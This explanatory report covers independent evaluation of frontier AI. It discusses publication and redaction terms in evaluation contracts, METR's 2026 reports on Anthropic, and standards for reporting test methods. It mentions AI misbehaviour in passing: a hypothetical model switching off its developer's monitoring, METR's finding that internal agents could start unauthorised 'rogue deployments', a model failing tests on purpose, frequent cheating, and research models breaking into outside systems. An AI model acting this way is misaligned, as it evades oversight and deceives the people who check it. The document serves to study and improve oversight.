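Security is a good reason to be careful about which evaluators get access. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any. METR allows only approved software on its computers, uses extra encryption for some sensitive material, and automatically escalates security alerts left unresolved for 12 hours or more. A small evaluator may struggle to afford all this. But these measures address theft and leaks, and a developer can require them without controlling a report's conclusions.

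Evaluators make mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum points out that evaluators' methods vary in quality, and someone who knows how a model works may notice a misconfigured test that an outsider missed. Developers need to see a draft to correct such errors, but they don't need a right to approve it. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication as notice, not for approval, and made minor corrections in response.

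Readers can also see the effect of a developer's comments if the evaluator publishes both versions of its review. METR published its original review of Anthropic's February risk report along with an update that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and explained the differences in an appendix. Outside evaluators can scrutinize redactions too. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, and METR discussed the redactions planned for the public version.

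### Showing the evidence in confidence

When a developer has a good reason to keep evidence from the public, an evaluator may still be able to show it to someone with the power to act. On 27 November 2026, a committee of the British Parliament tested how far Anthropic would allow this when its chair, Liam Byrne, asked the company for the full version of METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

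Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, recognising the case against publishing the material but arguing that Anthropic could still share it confidentially with a committee responsible for scrutinising AI. Byrne made a new request for a confidential copy by 11 December.

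Byrne was right that confidential disclosure differs from publication, and Anthropic's stated reason mostly concerns publication. Sharing the report in confidence still carries some risk, since every extra reader could leak it. A parliamentary committee may also lack the technical staff to judge the evidence. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which already tests unreleased models, would be a safer first recipient and could tell the committee whether it agreed with METR.

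The developer's board is another possible recipient, and the September letter calls for evaluators to have prompt and unfiltered contact with it. Directors can already see the company's secrets, so confidentiality is no reason for managers to block that contact. But directors have a duty to the company and may hold shares in it. A contract should therefore let the evaluator approach both the board and a public authority.

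### A model clause

A publication right can fail because of a single badly written term. Evaluators should look at six in particular:

- Confidential information. The definition should list what the developer wants to protect, and should exclude the evaluator's own conclusions and the terms of the contract.
- The review period. Without a deadline, a developer can delay a report until the model is obsolete. It could also release the model while the review continues.
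- Grounds for redaction. A ground such as "commercial sensitivity" is too broad, because any bad result could hurt sales.
- Disputes. Somebody other than the developer should decide whether a redaction fits the agreed grounds, and both sides should choose that person before they have a finding to argue about.
- Disclosure of redactions. The evaluator should always mark them, so that readers can take an unmarked passage as complete.
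- Confidential reporting. The evaluator should be able to go to the board and a named public authority without first asking the managers it may be criticising.

A short clause could cover all six:

> The evaluator may publish its methods, results and conclusions, and the terms of this agreement, without the developer's consent. It will send the developer a draft ten working days before publication. The developer may point out errors, and may require the evaluator to remove details that would help someone cause serious harm, expose a security weakness, identify a customer or private individual, or reveal a trade secret that the developer has identified in writing. The developer may not remove a conclusion about risk, or any result because it is unfavourable. If the two sides disagree about a detail, a referee they chose before the work began will decide within five working days, and the evaluator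 may publish the rest in the meantime. The evaluator may restore details of a security weakness once the developer has fixed it, or after 90 days. The evaluator will mark each removal, give the reason, and state whether its conclusions depend on the missing material. At any time, it may show the full report in confidence to the developer's board and to the public authority named in this agreement. If the developer releases the model before the review ends, the evaluator may publish its conclusions immediately.

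Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers that a new training method has halved the time a developer needs to build a model, but that models trained this way switched off the company's monitoring in 3 of 200 internal tests. The monitoring result is alarming, and the training method would be very valuable to competitors.

Under the clause, the developer could remove the description of the method as a trade secret. It could also withhold the details of how the models switched off the monitoring, but only until it had fixed the weakness, and for no more than 90 days. It could not remove the result of 3 in 200, or the conclusion that its monitoring was unreliable. The board and the public authority could see everything on the first day.

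The two sides would probably disagree about the halved development time. The developer could argue that competitors would learn from the figure alone that such a method exists and is worth looking for. The evaluator could reply that the public needs to know how quickly more capable models might arrive. The referee might let the evaluator replace the number with "substantially faster" and publish the rest of the report on schedule.

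OpenAI's published terms would let it withhold approval from the whole report, because all the evidence came from unreleased models. METR could publish its conclusion about the monitoring under the terms EconoTimes described, but Anthropic would decide whether the 3 in 200 figure belonged in a protected category.

The clause cannot fully protect the developer's secret. Any wording that warned the public about the faster pace would also inform competitors, and even "substantially faster" would give them a hint. Some developers would refuse to sign for that reason. If only one evaluator insisted on the clause, it could lose the work to another with looser terms, as medical schools feared when they negotiated with drug companies. Evaluators would have a better chance of getting the clause if they all asked for it.

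## What readers could see in METR's 2026 reports

METR's terms changed from one publication to the next in 2026, but they were never as strong as the model clause. In May, it reported on four developers that could withhold their own information but had no right to approve the report. In October, it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report under terms that gave Anthropic a veto, which Anthropic never used. In November, it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

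| | May: Frontier Risk Report | October: misalignment review | November: research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evidence | Tests of internal models, plus private information from four companies | One internal document | Interviews and internal data from about 11 weeks at Anthropic |
| Developer's power over the text | Each company could withhold or anonymise its own non-public information | A veto, and redaction of any part | Redaction of any non-public information |
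| What developers removed | Supporting details | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Cuts that METR disclosed | Those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions | None to disclose | All that were important to its conclusions |

The three reports also covered different subjects, so differences between them do not all come from the contracts.

### May: four companies with a way out

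METR studied the companies' internal AI agents between 16 February and 16 March. It wrote a private report for each company. Each company chose which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR's announcement, reposted as backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, said that the companies "had no editorial control". The public report concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

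METR called these terms a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts that required a company's approval. It also explained that a company could leave the project silently, for any reason, until it approved its information for the public report. Each company could read METR's private findings before deciding whether to stay, which gave it something close to a veto over its own part. The report names four participants, but readers cannot know whether another company started and left.

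METR itself left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, and was fairly slow to challenge redactions. It attributed these choices partly to its need for good working relationships with the companies.

Leaving out weak claims is ordinary good practice. Avoiding comparisons between developers was a bigger loss for readers, because anyone deciding which developer needs closer supervision would want to compare them. A right to mark redactions doesn't help here, because an evaluator who never writes a sentence has no redaction to mark. The public knows METR left these things out only because METR chose to disclose it.

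### October: an unused veto

The October review had weaker legal protection. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's account of the danger that its models might act against the company's intentions. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR changed no conclusions during the publication review, and Anthropic's feedback led only to minor wording changes and some improvement in method.

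Of the three publications, this one has the fewest redactions but appears the least open when judged by the contract. METR had little confidential information to reveal because the review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report. METR's reviewers had started before Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR and did not have that access.

The clean result is also weak evidence of how Anthropic would have handled a damaging review, which it could have blocked without the public knowing. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for later work.

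### November: eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR began the third project on 12 August, a month before Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and finished on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staffed it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined the company's own figures on staffing, computing power for training, benchmark scores and how much its staff used AI.

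They also saw some of the company's most closely guarded information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR's report that lists measurements from different stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

The access still had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR had to work from the scores Anthropic supplied for them.

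As in its other evaluations, METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. It also disclosed that one member of its team was discussing a job with Anthropic.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and results that are easy to grade. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

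The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. As Brinsa explains, it covers uncertainty about each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR also tried other analyses, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

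When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

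### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic later explained the redactions to the British committee by saying that the missing material could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same argument in public.

METR could tell readers about the redactions under a transparency approach it had published on 14 October, about two weeks before the project ended. A table in the report lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR says the table and notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

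METR found it hard to describe some redactions clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to remove. A developer that can redact a finding can usually also object to a description that reveals it, so descriptions tend to get vaguer as the evidence gets more sensitive.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent research from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. That analysis is central to any forecast of how fast AI will improve. A bottleneck could arise, for example, if AI wrote code for experiments much faster but researchers then had to wait longer for computers to run the experiments.

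### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this claim at the time, along with Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's main software.

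Anthropic was less sure in the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that the speed-up was 1.97 by one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the result as roughly 2 rather than less than 2.

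Readers of the public report could not tell that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", would also have been true if the speed-up were only 1.3. Anthropic could defend that wording as its best guess, since 1.97 is below 2 and the company suspected that the real number was lower, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate.

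That number matters because it appears in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

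In the companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the companion review, yet it let METR publish a conclusion less reassuring than Anthropic's own. This is better evidence of METR's independence than the October review, where Anthropic may not have used its veto because it had nothing to object to. But METR published its correction on 5 November, almost three months after the public statement. An evaluator with the right to comment on a risk report when it first appears could have corrected the impression much sooner.

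### What readers could check

Readers could test some of METR's conclusions far better than others.

| METR's conclusion | What readers could examine | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | Scores of released models, and how the estimate changed with other methods | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models |
| Overall progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast | The benchmark analysis | How METR weighed the evidence it could not publish |
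| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | METR's stated reasoning | Some of the internal evidence for and against other causes |
| No obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration | The conclusion itself | The analysis of bottlenecks |
| "Roughly 2" would have been more informative in August | Anthropic's public wording | METR's account of the private report |

The benchmark estimate is the easiest to examine, but even METR relied on Anthropic for part of it. The scores of the newer unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one sudden jump, with no lasting change in its rate of progress. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. Outsiders can test a model once Anthropic releases it, but they may never get to test one that it keeps for internal use.

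The 80% estimate shows how much an outsider can work out without the missing evidence. On 28 November, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share was less than 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power to test their extra ideas. Some of the resulting progress then comes from the added computing power.

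Tadepalli illustrated this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of METR:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and by AI. Doubling labour alone would make progress about 1.46 times as fast, because 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46. Doubling both labour and research compute would make progress exactly twice as fast.

Tadepalli's argument concerns the computers used for experiments, so it doesn't contradict METR's finding that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But it changes how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, compared with less than 1.5 times if AI caused less than 50%. The company's threshold requires AI to be a plausible cause, so the disagreement bears directly on whether Anthropic has reached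 it.

A reader can follow both arguments but cannot settle the matter without detailed records of how Anthropic's research compute changed. Anthropic lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive.

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Cotra's article used the public version and Anthropic's policy to conclude that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The public version was therefore detailed enough for an informed reader to apply the company's policy to it. But Cotra had to start from METR's estimates, so Cotra's conclusion does not independently confirm them.

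### A visible loss or a verdict without evidence

The November report could be read as evidence that the system worked. METR published its main conclusions, including one that Anthropic had reason to dislike, and told readers that most of its best evidence was missing. Without that notice, they could have mistaken the benchmark analysis for the whole case. The notice also gave people with more power something specific to ask for. A British parliamentary committee requested the full version, and Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all.

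On the other reading, the public got METR's verdict without the evidence behind it. According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". That is a serious weakness when the team was not unanimous and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra had warned in September that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Other researchers need to see the evidence to learn how to weigh it, and they can learn from a published argument even when it turns out to be wrong.

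Anthropic's willingness to let the headline appear is weak evidence that the headline was right. People can often give extra weight to a finding that a company would prefer to hide, but rapid progress attracts investors, even though it alarms people worried about AI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that the report came out as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Nothing suggests that the planned sale influenced METR.

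The favourable reading is more convincing on the pace of progress and on Anthropic's August statement, where METR could show readers figures or describe a specific difference between two documents. The critical reading is more convincing on the cause of the acceleration and on bottlenecks. Because METR had the right to describe redactions, readers knew to be less confident about those two questions, but they also needed to know whether the missing evidence pointed to faster or slower progress.

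An evaluator could often provide that information without revealing a trade secret. For example, it could write that it estimated a speed-up of 1.6 from the public evidence alone, and 2 after including the redacted evidence. Readers would then know how much the conclusion depended on evidence they could not see, without learning anything about the developer's methods.

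## Reporting methods in enough detail to be checked

Redactions account for only some of the gaps in published evaluations. Evaluators and developers also omit details that nobody asked them to hide, such as how many times they ran a test or whether the model refused some questions.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, starts with an earlier question, which is exactly what someone is claiming about the system. A report needs enough detail for an outsider to answer all three questions.

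### What one score can hide

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks, below the 50 at which the developer would start to worry. The table lists what else the report should state so that readers can judge whether this result is reassuring. Each row adds one invented fact, independent of the other rows, that would change what the score means.

| The report should state | Suppose that | The score of 30% then means |
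|---|---|---|
| The claim tested | The developer claims that the model can't help a beginner, but the model worked alone | Only indirect evidence for the claim |
| Model version and safeguards | The model refused 40 tasks and solved 30 of the other 60 | Someone who got past the safeguards might solve about half |
| Tasks and how the evaluator chose them | The evaluator took the 100 shortest tasks from a set of 250 | The model would probably do worse on the full set |
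| Elicitation | 25 attempts failed because they reached a limit on computing | A bigger budget might raise the score to as much as 55% |
| Number of runs | The model had one try at each task; with ten tries, it solved 62 | An attacker who can keep trying should worry the developer more |
| Scoring, and who did it | An AI model graded the answers; a person checked 20 of the 70 failures and found 4 correct | The true score is probably about 44% |
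| Uncertainty | The 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 40% | A model that scored 36% may be no better |
| Failed or dropped tests | The evaluator ran two other hacking tests, with scores of 55% and 61% | It is the lowest of three results |
| Access | The evaluator could not see the model's reasoning | The model may have failed on purpose, or found answers online |
| Time allowed | The evaluator had three days and spent two fixing its tools | Some failures may be the evaluator's |
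| Limitations | No task involved a network that people were defending | Real attacks would be harder |

Most of these facts suggest the model is more dangerous than it looks, but the short tasks and undefended networks suggest it is less dangerous. Readers can't add the corrections together, because a model may fail the same task for two reasons. The bare score would be accurate in every row, so an evaluator could mislead readers without reporting anything false.

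OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model shows how much a test's format can matter. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines o3's results on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which models try to find what went wrong in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. When SecureBio later ran its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but readers had no warning that the test might be too easy to separate the two models.

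Differences like this also make it hard to compare companies' results. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how two companies reported results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs. OpenAI averaged o3-mini's results over four attempts and used a subset of 477 tasks. Google averaged Gemini 3's results over ten attempts and seems to have used every task.

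The computing budget can matter as much. UK AISI capped each task in a set of hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the researchers thought that without the cap, success rates would be too high to estimate the models' time horizons reliably.

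*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the limited access and short deadlines that evaluators face. Reporting methods in detail can't make up for these constraints, but it stops readers from mistaking a hurried test for a thorough one.

### Four reporting schemes

Several groups have turned such lists into reporting schemes. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard record that could accompany any evaluation, as a separate document or as part of a system card. It covers six kinds of information:

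- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what changes to the model would make the result out of date
- how they did it, and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how they were chosen and paid, and what contracts and conflicts of interest they had
- who reviewed the report, and how readers can send corrections.

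Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports published by developers and outside evaluators between 2023 and 2025. Each report got 0, 1 or 2 points for each kind of information. The averages were 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which covers selection, pay and contracts. Only seven reports gave any details of access or resources. Only three gave any details of integrity, and these mostly described the people hired to provide human scores for comparison. No report explained when its results would become obsolete.

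All three reports that scored points for integrity came from developers. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored zero, although outside evaluators have the most to gain from showing that they are independent. The survey used a coarse scale and predates AEF-1. METR's 2026 reports disclose much more about contracts and access, so the scores are a poor guide to its current practice.

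While Audit Cards concentrate on the circumstances of an evaluation, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives practical advice on running one. It was published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. The paper advises evaluators to divide their tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring, 70–80% for improving prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators who use the same tasks for tuning and scoring may choose prompts that happen to suit those tasks, which inflates the result.

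This precaution makes the final score less precise. An evaluator with 100 tasks would have at most 30 left for the final score. If the model solved 9 of those 30, the confidence interval would run from about 17% to 48%, compared with 22% to 40% if it solved 30 of 100. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. An evaluator with few tasks may do better to tune its prompts on a different test.

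The network also wants evaluators to keep full logs, record the settings they tried and rejected, and document whether safeguards were on. If an AI model grades the answers, people should check a sample of the grades. Evaluators should run each task several times, because a model's answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

The guidance covers only tests with automatic grading. It does not cover how to interpret results or how to test a model's tendencies, such as scheming. It leaves the problems specific to testing AI agents to other guides, although many of its practices apply to agent tests too. Much of METR's and Apollo's work therefore falls outside its scope.

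Canada's AI safety institute, part of the government department ISED, gives broader and shorter advice. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets a minimum of five disclosures: the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. ISED wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives an interval of 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may not be better. If both models took the same test, the evaluator can also compare them question by question, which is more sensitive than checking whether their intervals overlap.

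STREAM is the most detailed of the four schemes and the narrowest, covering only the tests of chemical and biological abilities that developers describe in reports on their models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria in six groups, covering the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's results, human or other comparison scores, and interpretation. For each criterion, a minimum answer earns half a point and a full answer earns one. For example, a developer that used only part of a test earns half a point for stating how many questions it used, and a full point if it also gives the size of the original test and explains how it chose the questions. Only information in the report itself counts, so readers don't have to search other papers.

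Reed and colleagues, who all helped write the STREAM standard, applied it to the developers' reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before it existed. For 16 of the 23 criteria compared, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation fully and specifying what result would disprove the developer's conclusion.

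The developers could have improved their reports by adopting one another's practices. On the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google's results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Google had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made the same results look much less alarming.

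A developer can score well on STREAM with a badly designed test, because the standard measures only how fully the test is reported. STREAM also has no criterion for who paid the evaluator or whether any tests went unreported. An outside evaluator could combine STREAM's questions about methods with those in Audit Cards about access and integrity. Audit Cards acknowledges that the extra paperwork could burden small organisations. STREAM reports that many of its criteria can be answered in a few sentences, and it provides a three-page template.

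### Evidence and verdicts

A completed checklist can still leave readers with little more than the evaluator's opinion. In September 2026, Cotra argued that evaluators should focus on producing evidence, because developers' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Evaluators should propose hypotheses about the risks, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but could form their own views on difficult scientific questions.

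Cotra expects three benefits from detailed reporting. First, developers could learn from each other's safety work, which is socially and legally hard to share in private and which their published reports rarely describe in enough practical detail for a competitor to copy. Second, scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have less to gain from moving fast than developers' employees do. Third, readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with choosing a friendly one.

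The first benefit conflicts less than it seems to with Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's November assessment, which was that the details could speed up competitors. That concern applies mainly to faster training methods, since a competitor that copies a better way to monitor its models becomes safer. Evaluators could publish much more about monitoring without revealing such training methods, although some techniques serve both purposes.

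The third benefit matters most for making evaluators trustworthy, and it requires the most detail. Cotra admits that METR did not give enough detail in its report on the attack on Hugging Face. METR described its methods in an appendix but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra attributes such gaps to limited staff time and the need to protect developers' intellectual property, and thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as METR could. But readers can interpret only the evidence that METR's methods found. Without the prompts and code, another team can't check whether a different search would have found something else.

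Apollo Research proposed a different approach five days after Cotra's essay. Evaluators would verify or disprove developers' safety claims and report the results publicly. This could work if developers first made their claims specific enough to test. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. An evaluator could confirm this by reading the company's policy, interviewing two engineers or tracing 1,000 randomly chosen sessions. Readers should trust these three checks to very different degrees, so even an evaluator that only tests claims has to publish its evidence.

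Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to get useful results from the access that developers have promised. An embedded evaluator sees far more than an outsider, but the public learns only what the evaluator can report. METR could not report most of the best evidence in its November assessment. An evaluator with ordinary access to a public model, however, can publish every harmless question and answer.

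Without access, though, outsiders may not know there is anything to investigate. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for disclosing in 2026 that their research models had broken into other organisations' systems. But nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified the incidents.

### Test questions that must stay secret

Evaluators have two good reasons not to publish everything. The first is contamination. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so a published test can end up in the training data of the next model, which may then have memorized the answers. Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that developers also often train on material similar to known tests to raise their scores, which can distort results even without a leak.

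The second reason is that the questions and answers in a test of dangerous abilities can help an attacker. This also justifies some redactions.

Contamination is easier to deal with, because evaluators can keep some questions private, as SecureBio does, and compare a model's scores on the public and private ones. Suppose an evaluator splits 200 questions at random and publishes half. If a later model answers 80 of the public questions correctly but only 60 of the private ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the evaluator should suspect contamination and rely on the lower score. ISED thinks evaluators need to withhold a large share of their questions, since developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material.

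An evaluator that tests a model on the developer's computers has to send its secret questions there, which could expose them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that evaluators need to protect their tests just as developers need to protect their models. A contract could require the developer to delete the questions and not train on them, but the evaluator would have to trust the developer to comply.

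One technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that can let two parties use each other's material without either copying it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute audited Google DeepMind through an enclave. Carly Tryens, writing for the institute, called it a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing".

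Sample questions help readers understand what a private test measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. One example would have made this clear and exposed only 3% of the test. Under STREAM, a developer can black out the pathogen, the genes and most of the answer, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. For full credit, the developer must state whether the example is typical. Otherwise it could choose an unusually hard question to make a low score look less worrying, or an easy one to make the test look harmless.

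When even a redacted example would be dangerous, ISED suggests describing how the evaluators created and checked the questions, and perhaps inventing a harmless equivalent. Readers could then judge the test's design but not the quality of the real questions.

### Registering the plan first

An evaluator can also commit to its methods before it sees the results, as medical researchers do when they register clinical trials. The international network considers this best practice and recommends that evaluators write and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they set up the model for testing.

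Registration deals with dropped tests better than a checklist can. If the evaluator in the invented example had registered all three of its hacking tests, readers would have noticed that two scores were missing. Registration also stops an evaluator from moving the threshold after seeing the score. In a sample answer, McCaslin and colleagues imagine a developer registering that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability, and that a higher score would require further testing.

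Newer schemes go further. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a check for a public plan dated before the evaluators built the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template for researchers to disclose which models and how many versions of a prompt they tried during development. Researchers may have good reasons to test 15 prompts, but readers should know if the final prompt was the one that gave the expected result.

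Researchers have already registered plans for testing models that did not yet exist. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), they first tested 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026, they fixed their data, 11 configurations, thresholds and rules for excluding answers. They then applied the plan to six models released later, treating only the first as the formal test of their prediction. An evaluator could register its plan while it waits for access, so that this work doesn't use up any of its few days with the model.

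Evaluators can't anticipate surprises like GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating, but their plan can include a rule for them, such as reporting the score under both the original method and any new one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of academic AI evaluations, instead registered its analysis and listed every departure from the plan. If a public plan would reveal too much about a test, the evaluator could deposit a dated copy with someone else and publish it alongside the results.

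*Reproducibility* (2025) cites research in which scientists recommended registration overall but found that it could lengthen projects and increase stress. Venues that publish AI research did not require it, so an evaluator gave up time and flexibility for little reward. Registration is least useful for open-ended investigations like the one at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, where the investigators did not know what they would find. Investigators can label such work as exploratory and register only the tests that will support a claim of safety.

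### Reviewers who can see everything

STREAM allows a developer to share details that must stay secret with an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The developer then loses no points for omitting the details. ISED similarly distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix the model.

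This works well for hazardous questions, because a few biologists with the right clearance can judge them as well as a large audience could. It works less well for disputed judgments, such as whether a model's good behaviour is genuine. Readers have to trust the reviewer's verdict on these just as they have to trust the original report, so Cotra's argument applies equally to both.

Readers learn much more when a reviewer reports, for example, that it read all 100 tasks, regraded 30 answers and disagreed with two of the original grades than when it writes only "We found the methods sound." But a reviewer can't tell from the records alone whether the model would get the same score with another team's prompts and tools.

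## Repeating an evaluation independently

A second team has to run the test to find out whether it would get the same score. What this can show depends on how much of the original evaluation the second team changes.

### Three ways to check a result

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks and concludes that the model would be little help to criminals. A second team could check this in three ways.

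| | What the second team does | What agreement shows | What disagreement could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Rescores and reanalyses the model's saved answers | The evaluator calculated the score correctly | A mistake in the scoring, code or report |
| Replication | Runs the same test on the same model and collects new answers | The score probably wasn't a fluke or one team's slip | Chance, a different set-up, a changed model, or a mistake by either team |
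| Replication with a different method | Tests the same claim with other tasks, tools or scoring | The conclusion doesn't depend on one test | The tests measure different things, or one of them is flawed |

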